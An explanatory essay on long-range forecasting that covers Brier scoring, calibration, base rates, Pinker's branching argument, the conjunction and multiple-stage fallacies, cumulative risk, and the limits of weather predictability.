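# Long-Range Forecasting and the Compounding of Uncertainty

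## What a long-range forecast is and how it is judged

Long-range forecasting means predicting what will happen ten or more years from now. Governments do it when they plan pensions and power stations, and philosophers rely on it when they argue about what people today owe to people in later centuries. Almost everyone agrees that a forecast deserves less confidence the longer its horizon, which is the time between making the forecast and the date it is about. They disagree about how fast confidence should fall and whether it should fall at the same rate for every subject.

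Predictability probably declines faster in some fields than in others. Astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead, while weather forecasters cannot predict the details of a storm more than a few weeks ahead. Human affairs lie somewhere between. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, write that predictability tends to decline over time but that "its rate of descent is variable". They think it far-fetched that anyone could name the president of the United States 25 years out, but less far-fetched that someone could foresee which countries will acquire nuclear weapons in that time, because countries seldom do so and experts know some of the causes.

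The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, defines a long-range forecast as one covering 30 days to two years in its *Definitions of Meteorological Forecasting Ranges*. People who study forecasts of technology and politics usually set the threshold at ten years, as Muehlhauser (2019) did in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a survey of old forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The EA Forum's entry *Long-range forecasting* gives the same figure but notes that no definition is generally agreed on. Under this definition, anyone who starts testing long-range forecasts today must wait at least a decade for the first result.

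### Four kinds of claim

Two forecasts with the same horizon can still differ greatly in difficulty, because they can claim very different things. Take an imaginary product, solar paint: a house paint that turns at least a tenth of the sunlight falling on it into electricity. Suppose that in 2026 the best laboratory sample manages 5%, and that the record has been rising by half a percentage point a year. Someone might then make any of these claims:

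- *Possibility*: solar paint can exist.
- *Date*: shops will sell solar paint by 2050.
- *Trend*: the best laboratory sample will convert 15% of sunlight by 2050.
- *Scenario*: a Korean firm will patent solar paint in 2033, Spain will subsidize it in 2036, a fire in Seville will halt sales for two years, and by 2050 a third of Spanish houses will have a coat of it.

The possibility claim has no time horizon. A chemist can defend it from known physics without guessing what anybody will choose to fund. The economist Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who calls this kind of work "exploratory engineering". Drexler's example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed about a century ago that rockets could open up a world beyond the Earth, but did not establish who would build them or when. The weakness of a possibility claim is that it can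 hardly be proved wrong. If there is no solar paint by 2050, the chemist can reply that nobody tried hard enough.

The date claim depends on the physics and on the decisions of investors, manufacturers, fire inspectors, and homeowners, who must prefer the paint to ordinary panels. But any firm and any chemistry could make it true, because the claim covers an outcome class, meaning a set of futures that share a feature. Here the shared feature is that solar paint is on sale in shops.

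For the trend claim, the forecaster has to judge whether the causes of past gains will continue to produce them. At half a point a year, the record reaches 15% in 2046, with four years to spare. Extending a trend works best for quantities with a lot of inertia. Population is the standard case, since most of the people who will be alive in ten years are alive now. *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data* (Armstrong, 2001) gives it as a subject where forecasters extrapolate over the long term. But if physics caps solar paint at 12%, the trend claim fails, though the date claim can still come true.

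A scenario is one specific sequence of events, and each detail a forecaster adds can only lower its probability. The Spanish story includes the sale of solar paint by 2050, so it cannot be more probable than the date claim, which cannot be more probable than the possibility claim. A chemist could assign 95% to the possibility claim, 50% to the date claim and far less than 1% to the Spanish story without contradicting herself. The statement "Nobody can predict what will happen with solar paint by 2050" is plainly right about the scenario, but it may be wrong about the date and possibility claims.

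Real forecasting exercises have blurred the difference between these claims. In a study reported in 1964, the research institute RAND asked experts to list breakthroughs they regarded as urgently needed and "feasible within the next 50 years", according to the National Academies. An expert who lists solar paint might mean that a laboratory could make it by then, or that people will be using it.

Loose wording also makes a forecast hard to judge. One forecast in Muehlhauser's collection, from 1972, put the carbon dioxide concentration at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check against the measurements. Another, from 1964, was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, and Muehlhauser asks what accuracy would count as reliable. Tetlock and colleagues test a question's wording by considering whether a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it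 means. "Shops will sell solar paint by 2050" does not quite pass, because the clairvoyant might have to ask whether one tin in one shop would count.

### Scoring a probability

Even a precise forecast is hard to judge if the forecaster doesn't say how sure she was. As Muehlhauser points out, a forecaster who gets half of her predictions right has done badly if she was 90% confident in each, but not if she was 50% confident. People use words such as "likely" for very different degrees of confidence, so researchers ask for probabilities instead.

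The usual way to score a probability comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the U.S. Weather Bureau. Write *f* for the stated probability, and *x* for the outcome: 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score of a single forecast is

$$(f - x)^2$$

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all her forecasts. Lower is better. Suppose she gives solar paint a 90% chance of reaching the shops by 2050. If it does, she scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it does not, she scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, whatever happens, because 0.5 is equally far from 0 and from 1.

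Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, and squaring the gap between forecast and outcome achieves this. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she states 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it worsens to 0.25, the same score she would get by stating 50%. At 100% it is 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

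Scales differ between publications. Brier summed the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern scores for yes-or-no questions. Some writers put a minus sign in front of the score so that higher is better.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the 90% forecast about solar paint fails, the forecaster may have been wrong, or she may have met the one case in ten that she allowed for. Separating skill from luck takes many questions. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives an example in which every event has a true probability of 50%, one forecaster knows this, and another always says 60%. The first scores 0.25 every time, while the second scores either 0.16 or 0.36, for an average of 0.26. The second forecaster's disadvantage is only 0.01 per question, but luck moves her score by 0.1 in either direction.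 She still has about a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions, and about 2% after 400. Football fans can collect 400 results in a season or two, but it is much harder for researchers to collect 400 independent results on 25-year forecasts, especially since one war or recession can settle many of the questions together.

### The forecast to beat

Whether a Brier score of 0.1 is good depends on how hard the questions are. A forecaster can score very well by predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. To find out whether she knows anything, we compare her score with that of a baseline forecast, a simple rule that takes no insight to apply, such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues." Meteorologists define skill as the improvement over such a baseline.

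A common baseline uses the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in comparable cases. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best by stating 30% every time, which scores 0.21 on the modern scale. If she predicts "no rain" every time, she is right 7 times out of 10 but gets a worse score of 0.30. The ten real forecasts in Brier's example scored about 0.095, less than half the base-rate score, so the forecasters seem to have known something about which days would be wet, though ten forecasts are far too few to be sure.

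Base rates are harder to estimate over long horizons. Brier's 30% is known only after the fact, so a forecaster has to estimate it from the past, which may be a poor guide to the next 25 years. She also has to decide which cases are comparable, a problem Tetlock and colleagues faced with nuclear weapons. The base rate of new nuclear powers is tiny if all 200 or so countries count, including Iceland and Fiji, and much larger if only countries with a plausible route to a bomb do. Similarly, a forecaster could compare solar paint with every coating that ever worked in a laboratory, or only with those that already had a manufacturer behind them.

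The baseline also affects how we should read a decline in accuracy at longer horizons. Suppose that 2% of countries change their borders within 5 years, and 10% within 25 years. A forecaster who knows only these two rates scores about 0.02 on the 5-year questions and 0.09 on the 25-year questions. She has no skill at either horizon, and her score is more than four times worse at 25 years because more borders change in the longer period. To learn how quickly skill declines, we need to compare forecasters with a baseline at each horizon. Comparing raw scores across subjects is no easier, and MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to do it.

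### Calibrated but useless

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she said 70%, and her other probabilities match outcomes equally well. Calibration is only part of what one wants from a forecaster.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, have a simple example. In some town it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. Three people forecast the weather there:

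| Forecaster | Odd days (rain) | Even days (dry) | Calibration error | Sorting error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cleo | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Ben is perfectly calibrated because he forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day and it rains on half of the days, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Cleo is badly calibrated, since it always rains when she says 75% and never when she says 25%, but people who follow her forecasts will soon learn which ones mean rain. The Brier score includes both kinds of error, because it equals calibration error plus sorting error. Sorting error, which Foster and Hart call "refinement", is how mixed the outcomes are among cases that received the same forecast.

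Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Forecasters can follow a mechanical procedure that guarantees it in the long run whatever happens, which is why Foster and Hart recommend testing experts by the Brier score instead. For example, suppose an analyst gives every country on a list the same chance of building a bomb within 25 years. If that chance matches the share of countries that do, she is perfectly calibrated, even though her forecasts don't distinguish North Korea from Sweden.

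### Unreliable or overconfident

Critics of long-range forecasting make two complaints that are easy to run together. One is that the forecasts are unreliable: they do badly when somebody scores them, perhaps no better than a baseline. The other is that they are overconfident: the forecasters' stated certainty exceeds their accuracy. (Meteorologists use "reliability" as a technical term for calibration, so in their papers an overconfident forecast is unreliable by definition. The everyday sense is the useful one here.)

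Ben is unreliable but not overconfident, because he correctly claims to know nothing. A forecaster who says 99% and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but reliable enough that most of us would be glad to have her advice. Many people are both unreliable and overconfident. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that when people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true answer, it does so as little as 50% of the time. A forecaster who says 90% and is right half the time has a Brier score of 0.41, far worse than the 0.25 she would have received by always saying 50%.

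Professional forecasters can be overconfident. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, which found that the forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time.

In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York examined whether overconfidence grows with the horizon by comparing professional forecasters' squared errors with those implied by their own stated uncertainty. Less than a year ahead, the forecasters were if anything too cautious. Between one and two years ahead, their squared errors were two to four times as large as their stated uncertainty implied. The finding is firmer for economic growth than for inflation, where the margin of error is wide enough that there may be no overconfidence.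 The study's two-year horizon is also far short of ten years. Still, the pattern is worrying for longer-range forecasts, because these forecasters became overconfident as their task became harder.

The two faults need different remedies. A forecaster can correct overconfidence by comparing her past forecasts with their outcomes. If it rained on only 40% of the days when she said 70%, she can say 40% on such days from now on, and her score will improve although she has learned nothing new about the weather. A forecaster who cannot tell the cases apart needs better information, which may not exist for some questions. Even correcting overconfidence takes a long time if the outcomes are far off. A weather forecaster can add to her record every day, but someone who makes 25-year forecasts must wait 25 years before she can make her first correction.

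## Pinker's branching argument and the arithmetic behind it

In a December 2023 Quillette interview, *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker offered an arithmetic argument that the distant future is unpredictable. Such an argument, if it worked, would settle the question without a 25-year wait for forecasts to be scored. Pinker supposes that ten things can happen tomorrow, that each can lead to ten further outcomes, and that each of those can lead to ten more, and he concludes that "the confidence that any particular scenario will come about should be infinitesimal."

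Pinker criticizes longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. It developed within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. Pinker endorses the movement's founding idea, but he thinks some of its members have become preoccupied with outlandish futures. His example is the worry that rogue AI or runaway nanobots will wipe out humanity, and so prevent trillions of uploaded minds from living in a galaxy-wide computer. He calls planning for centuries or millennia ahead misguided, and says it could do harm by adding to the fear of extinction that is leading young people to despair. He wants to prevent nuclear war, but mainly because it would be terrible if it happened in this decade.

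In the same interview, he accuses people who expect AI to destroy humanity of "an unwillingness to multiply out the improbabilities". He says their scenario requires an AI that can solve any problem and controls the planet "down to the last molecule". He doesn't list the stages or give their probabilities.

In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker raises a different doubt, writing that risk assessments "fall apart when they deal with highly improbable events in complex systems". Because we cannot replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, he regards a stated probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 as little more than a report of how confident the assessor feels. He doesn't think past wars or cyberattacks help much either. Their sizes may follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme events are rare but not astronomically rare. However, the few data points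 at the extreme are too scattered to give a reliable estimate.

A critic can't easily make both complaints about the same forecast, because nobody can call the chance of an AI catastrophe infinitesimal if it is impossible to estimate.

Pinker thinks it can be reasonable to express one's confidence as a number. He said so in 2023 when the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, asked him about putting a probability on human extinction from AI. He made an exception for cases of "spectacular ignorance", where people are in effect picking numbers at random. The physicist David Deutsch was stricter and would use probabilities only for physically random processes. Pinker answered with prediction markets, including one on whether Harvard's president would have to resign by the end of the year, and with Tetlock's finding that people who put numbers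 on their beliefs and revise them regularly outperform pundits. Those examples show that numbers can be useful when the answers arrive soon, but they don't settle where spectacular ignorance begins.

Pinker returned to the subject in 2026. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, addressed to a blogger who had challenged him to a debate, Pinker (2026) accepted that AI is dangerous but warned that "doomerism may be counterproductive". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) declined to treat the matter as a friendly exchange and called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable. In November, Pinker published a longer essay on AI doom and appeared on a podcast, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). Its announcement includes the question of where "precise-sounding estimates of our odds of extinction" come from. Pinker raised the same doubt in 2018, and it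 doesn't depend on branching.

### The argument step by step

Pinker's argument takes him three sentences, and he leaves some of its premises unstated. Written out in full, it might run like this:

1. At every step, ten different things can happen.
2. All ten are equally likely.
3. Paths that have separated never lead back to the same situation.
4. A forecast about the far future names one path.
5. So a forecast that reaches *n* steps ahead has a probability of 10⁻ⁿ.
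6. Planning for the far future makes sense only if some forecast about it deserves more confidence than that.
7. So we should not plan for the far future.

The probability of any particular path is one in a thousand after three steps and one in ten billion after ten. If each step takes a day, as Pinker's "tomorrow" suggests, any particular path through the next decade has a probability of about 10⁻³⁶⁵². But Pinker thinks we should work to prevent a nuclear war in this decade, and most people will book a holiday more than ten days ahead. If counting steps were enough to rule out planning for the year 3000, it would rule out those plans too.

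Premise 6 concerns decisions and is doubtful even for short horizons, since people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. The mathematics depends on the assumptions that the paths have equal weights, that they are separate, and that a forecast names a single path.

### Unequal branches

Real branches are rarely equally likely. Suppose that each step has nine possible surprises, each with a 1% chance, and a 91% chance of going as expected. The expected path through ten steps then has a probability of 0.91¹⁰, or about 39%. If all ten outcomes at each step were equally likely, it would be one in ten billion. Over 100 steps, the 39% falls to about 0.008%.

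So unequal weights slow the decline without stopping it, and they slow it more when surprises are rarer. With a 9% chance of a surprise at each step, the probability of the expected path halves about every seven steps. With a 0.1% chance, it halves about every 693 steps. Surprises in the Moon's motion are far rarer still, which is why eclipses are so predictable. Anyone who wants to forecast human affairs from one long chain of events has to explain why surprises should be that rare in their subject.

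### Paths that meet again

Paths can also rejoin. Suppose solar paint is on sale for €100 a tub, and each year its price is equally likely to rise or fall by €1. After ten years, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible price histories, each with a probability of about 0.1%. But there are only 11 possible final prices, because many histories end at the same price. For example, 252 histories have five rises and five falls in some order, and all of them end at €100.

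| Price after ten years | Number of histories | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 252 | 24.6% |
| €98 or €102 | 420 | 41.0% |
| €96 or €104 | 240 | 23.4% |
| €94 or €106 | 90 | 8.8% |
| €92 or €108 | 20 | 2.0% |
| €90 or €110 | 2 | 0.2% |

A forecaster who names one history has about a 0.1% chance of being right. If she says that the tub will cost €100, her chance is about 25%, and if she says "between €98 and €102", it is about 66%. Her chances are higher with these claims because many histories would make them true, not because she has special insight into the paint market.

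The difference grows with the horizon. After a century there are about 10³⁰ price histories but only 101 possible prices. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the starting price, grows with the square root of the number of years, so it is about €3 after ten years and €10 after a hundred. Over the same span, the chance of a price of exactly €100 falls from 25% to 8%, but the chance of a price within €10 of that is still about 73% after a hundred years.

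In some processes the probability levels off. Suppose a country has two parties, and whichever one governs has a 70% chance of winning the next election. The chance that today's governing party will be in power after two elections is 58%, because it can win both or lose office and regain it. After three elections the chance is 53%, and it approaches 50% as the horizon lengthens, without ever dropping below it. Yet the chance that the party will win ten elections in a row is only 2.8%. Someone who knows nothing about the politics of the 2080s should therefore fall back on the base rate, which here is one half, rather than assume a probability near zero.

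Both examples favor the forecaster. The branches of the paint tree rejoin because tomorrow's price depends only on today's. Two real markets with the same price might have different owners, patents and fire regulations, which could drive their prices apart again. In some physical systems, tiny differences between two starting points grow until the outcomes have nothing in common. We cannot tell from the arithmetic which kind of system we are dealing with.

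### One path or many

Pinker's sentence about "any particular scenario" is right, at least for scenarios with many uncertain steps, but many claims about the distant future are about outcome classes, which include many scenarios. After three steps of Pinker's tree there are 1,000 futures, each with a probability of 0.1%. If shops sell solar paint in 600 of them, the chance of solar paint being sold is 60%. One more step produces 10,000 futures, each a tenth as likely, but the chance of solar paint might stay at 60%, rise to 90% or fall to 5%, depending on facts about solar paint that can't be worked out from the number of futures.

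Pinker makes long-range forecasts of this kind himself. In the 2018 essay, he writes that even if humanity survives for another billion years, the Earth will not, because the Sun will grow hotter and boil away the oceans. Countless histories lead to that result. He also forecasts from a base rate, pointing out that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years and that it is hard to insist that humans will be an exception. In the 2023 interview, he credits the political scientist Francis Fukuyama with anticipating the direction of history in 1989, since there are many more democracies now than there were then. Fukuyama didn't need to predict which countries would hold elections in which years to make that forecast.

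Pinker attacks both specific scenarios and a broader outcome class. A future in which trillions of uploaded minds inhabit a galaxy-wide computer requires many specific developments, and an AI that kills everyone to make paperclips is also a specific scenario. "Humanity will die out before 2200" is an outcome class, to which nuclear war, engineered diseases, AI and causes that nobody has thought of could all contribute. It may still be very unlikely. Pinker has reasons for thinking so in the case of AI, such as his view that intelligence doesn't come with a desire to dominate, but these are claims about AI that counting branches does not strengthen.

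### When a longer horizon raises the probability

A longer horizon makes some forecasts more likely to come true. If an event has a chance *f* of happening in any one year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years, its cumulative risk, is

$$1 - (1 - f)^T$$

The formula calculates the chance that the event never happens and subtracts it from 1. For an event with a 1% chance each year, the chance of getting through without it is 0.99 for one year and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, for a century. So the cumulative risk is 63.4% over a century, compared with 9.6% over a decade.

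Pinker knows that longer periods give events more chances to occur. In the dialogue with Deutsch, he lists neglect of this rule among common errors of reasoning, though the transcript swaps the two periods, so an event appears less likely over ten years than over one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson applies the rule to nuclear war in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*. He writes that even a chance of "only" 0.5% a year would be catastrophically high over the decades of the nuclear era, and that Pinker knows this too. By the formula, 0.5% a year amounts to about 30% over 70 years and 39% over a century.

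These figures hold only if the yearly chance stays the same and each year is independent of the others, and neither can safely be assumed. If the risk starts at 1% a year but better precautions cut it by a twentieth every year, the cumulative risk never exceeds about 18%, even over millions of years. A forecaster who expects people to learn from near misses can therefore accept a worrying 1% risk for this year without accepting a 63% risk for the century.

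Uncertainty about the yearly chance also affects the risk over a century. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, which averages 1%. The low rate gives a 9.5% risk over the century and the high rate gives 85%, so her overall risk is their average, 47%. A known yearly chance of 1% would give 63%. For her the years are not independent, because each quiet year is evidence for the low rate.

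The formula also doesn't predict when the event will happen. With a constant 1% annual risk, the chance that the event first happens in year 50 is only about 0.6%. It can therefore be safe to forecast that an event will happen by 2126, even when it would be reckless to forecast that it will happen in 2076.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

Pinker's argument is most useful as a warning about how people judge stories. Details that make a story less probable can make it seem more probable. This error is called the conjunction fallacy, and the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that professional forecasters are prone to it.

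Their subjects were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the superpowers would suspend relations. Suspension must be at least as likely as invasion and suspension together. But the average estimate was 0.14% for suspension alone and 0.47% for the combination. (The averages are geometric means, which suit estimates that range from below 0.01% to 50% or more.)

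The forecasters made the same mistake about oil. They gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% drop in American consumption, and a 0.36% chance to the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices. In a similar test on 245 students, the estimates were 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for such a flood after an earthquake in California.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge the chance that both will happen. An invasion of Poland would have made a diplomatic break quite likely. This seems to have raised the forecasters' estimate for the two events together, even though that estimate also had to account for the chance of no invasion.

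This supports Pinker's suspicion of vivid accounts of AI doom. The details in a believable story of how an AI escapes, raises money and builds a weapon help to persuade readers but make the story less likely. In *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about both human reasoning and the dangers of AI, argued from the Istanbul result that forecasters should recoil from the word "and" and cut the probability of such a combination by a factor of at least four. A fourfold cut would have brought the 0.47% down to about 0.12%, just below the estimate for suspension alone.

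However, the experiment doesn't show which of the two estimates was wrong. Nobody in Istanbul saw both questions. The people who read about Poland may have answered too high because the story was persuasive, or the people who didn't may have answered too low because they overlooked a real way a diplomatic break could happen. In the second case, the remedy is to raise the estimate for the broad outcome.

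Tversky and Kahneman also note that reasoning from scenarios leads people to underrate outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. In their example, each way a careful plan could fail may look too improbable to worry about, even if the plan is as likely to fail as to succeed. A catastrophe with many possible causes would be easy to underrate for the same reason.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

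People who try to avoid the conjunction fallacy can make the opposite mistake and underestimate the chance that a series of events will all happen. In August 2015, Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts, estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He divided the campaign into six stages, which the wiki article *Multiple Stage Fallacy* lists as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* explains that he multiplied the six probabilities and got 0.0156, a little under 2%.

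Trump won the nomination. That alone does not show that Silver's 2% estimate was wrong, since unlikely things happen, but his figures already looked doubtful by late March 2016, when Trump had passed four stages. The two remaining 50% stages implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets put his chance at about 75%.

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses the case to describe a general error in which someone divides an outcome into stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a very small number. He finds three faults in the usual calculation. People don't update enough on the supposition that the earlier stages went well. They treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. They are also reluctant to give any stage a probability as high as 95%, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

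Failing to update after each stage can make a large difference. Suppose that in August 2015 there was a 25% chance that Trump's support was solid, in which case he would pass each stage with 95% probability, and a 75% chance that it was flimsy, in which case he would pass each with 35% probability. Each stage, taken on its own, has a 50% chance, as Silver said (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.5). But the chance of passing all six is 18.5%, about twelve times Silver's figure, because solid support helps at every stage. Once Trump has passed four stages, his support is almost certainly solid, so his chance of passing the other two is about 86%.

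Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, regard this dependence between the stages as the real flaw in Silver's estimate. They also suggest a check. All 17 initial candidates had to attract attention, survive scrutiny and collect delegates. If each had a 1 in 64 chance, their chances would add up to only 27%, when the total should be 100% because somebody had to be nominated. Silver later conceded, in a post that Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes, that "we made a big mistake" and that his early forecasts had not been based on a statistical model.

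The reluctance to use high probabilities causes an error that is harder to notice. Ten stages at 80% multiply to 11%, while ten stages at 95% multiply to 60%. If an event really has a 50% chance and a skeptic divides it into ten equal stages, he must give each one 93% to get the right answer. Few people can reliably tell 93% from 80%, and someone who has read about overconfidence may feel that 80% is more responsible.

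Yudkowsky advises against the method altogether, which goes too far. The multiplication itself is always valid if the probabilities are the right ones:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

Here the vertical bar means "given". The method is sound if the outcome requires every stage, the forecaster estimates each probability assuming that all the earlier stages have happened, and she adds the probability of any other routes to the same outcome. It suits a rocket launch because engineers know which parts have to work and can test many of them.

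Yudkowsky had criticized Jeff Kaufman's staged estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he adds that working through the stages helps when one has little else to go on and guards against overoptimistic planning. But his estimate had about 30 stages, and a comment appended to Yudkowsky's piece points out how hard it is to condition properly on so many. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that everything would go well up to and including the years in storage. If it did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, and then most of the later obstacles would look smaller too.

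Pinker's call to "multiply out the improbabilities" is subject to the same tests. A machine that could solve almost any problem would presumably be more likely to gain power than an ordinary machine, so one should not estimate the two probabilities separately and multiply them. Some catastrophes may also not require control of the planet down to the last molecule, just as a nuclear war does not. Someone who believes that AI will probably kill us all should still be able to say which events must happen and how likely each one is. Multiplying the probabilities can reveal an unlikely step in that person's account, but only if the skeptic estimates them with the same care.

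### Confidence that nothing drastic will happen

The branching argument applies equally to confident forecasts of a calm future. Any particular story of steady progress through 2200 is as improbable as a story of disaster with the same number of steps. An optimist who answers that things could go well in many ways is talking about an outcome class, and a pessimist can likewise point to the many ways things could go badly.

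Over a long period, "nothing drastic will happen" can even be the claim more likely to be wrong, because it has to be true every year. With a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, a forecast of no catastrophe is 99% likely to be right for next year but 37% likely for the next century. A long record of survival offers limited reassurance about extinction in particular, since people can only look back on histories in which it has not happened.

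Aaronson makes the objection with an imaginary book from 1923 about the improving condition of Europe's Jews. Its author admits that the progress could be reversed, but argues that "an insane number of things would need to go wrong simultaneously". Fanatics would have to take over almost the whole continent and be competent enough to hunt down every Jew, and for some reason the victims would have to be unable to escape. He concludes that the sober forecast is more progress, with occasional setbacks. This is the multiple-stage fallacy, because he treats events with common causes as separate accidents. Aaronson chose his example knowing what happened next, so it shows that such reasoning can fail terribly, but not how often it fails, and many warnings of catastrophe from the same century came to nothing.

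Pinker has sometimes been too confident in this direction. His 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* lists a nuclear world war that would end civilization among the things that people "no longer have to worry about". In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019), the Swedish mathematician Häggström calls this unfounded, because the reasons for concern had never gone away. In the 2023 interview, Pinker admits that Russia's invasion of Ukraine shocked those who, like him, had thought war between states was becoming obsolete. He says he still hopes that it is, but not with much confidence.

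His later writing is more guarded. In the 2018 essay he describes nuclear war as a real threat that is nowhere near being solved, and writes that "No one can prophesy that a cataclysm will never happen." His optimism in *Enlightenment Now* is conditional, in that he thinks humanity can solve its problems if it sustains the forces that have solved them so far. That is a fair reply to the charge that he predicts a calm future. But people who worry about AI often make conditional claims too, such as that it could destroy us unless we take precautions, and Pinker's branching argument is no stronger against their claims than against his own.

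## How fast errors grow in systems that can be measured

How long a forecast stays useful depends on how fast its errors grow, which a forecaster cannot learn by counting branches. Researchers have measured this growth for several systems, including the weather, the planets and the prices of technologies, and it follows different patterns. A small mistake about today's weather multiplies until the forecast is worthless, while errors in forecasts of a technology's price build up more gradually from each year's surprises. Some quantities return to an average after every disturbance, so a forecast for 20 years ahead can be almost as good as one for ten.

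### Weather

The weather is chaotic, which means that tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially. If an error starts at size $e_0$ and doubles every *d* days, its size after *t* days is

$$e(t) = e_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

Forecast errors stop growing when the forecast differs from the real weather as much as two randomly chosen days in the same season differ from each other. By then, forecasting the seasonal average would be more accurate. Suppose January temperatures in some town typically differ from their average by 4°C. Someone who always forecasts the average has a mean squared error of 4² = 16. A forecast whose errors have stopped growing is no better than the temperature on some other January day. Its mean squared error is 16 + 16 = 32, because both the forecast and the actual temperature vary around the average.

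Exponential growth also limits how much better instruments can extend a forecast. Suppose errors double every day, and a forecast becomes useless once its error is 1,000 times as large as at the start. The forecast then lasts about ten days. Each tenfold improvement in the instruments' accuracy adds only 3.3 days.

Meteorologists have long put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, the figure comes from a 1960s computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

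The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found a reason why better instruments might never extend forecasts very far. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that observers cannot tell some fluids from random systems, even though exact laws govern the fluids. In his model, errors about small features, such as thunderclouds, double faster than errors about large ones, such as winter storms, and they spread from the small features to the large. Finer measurements remove the slow-growing errors and leave the fast-growing ones, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If one improvement adds four days, the next might add two days and the one after that a single day. Even endless improvements would then add no more than eight days in total, and this finite limit is the butterfly effect in its strict sense.

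In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated how much further weather forecasts could improve. Useful forecasts of large weather systems reached about ten days ahead, up from seven days three decades earlier. When the researchers cut the errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of their current size, they could forecast these systems up to five days further ahead, but the gain was much smaller for small features such as thunderstorms.

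In one of their experiments, a forecast that started on 24 December 2015 missed a severe cold spell in northern Europe 15 days later, near the limit of predictability. The researchers then changed the starting conditions by about a tenth of the usual uncertainty and ran the model again. The new run forecast slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States, where the real temperatures were normal or a little high.

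### A challenge to the two-week limit

Weather models that learn from past data have reopened the question. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used Google DeepMind's GraphCast to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They knew what weather had followed each one, so they adjusted the starting state until GraphCast's forecast matched that weather as closely as possible. This reduced the error after ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

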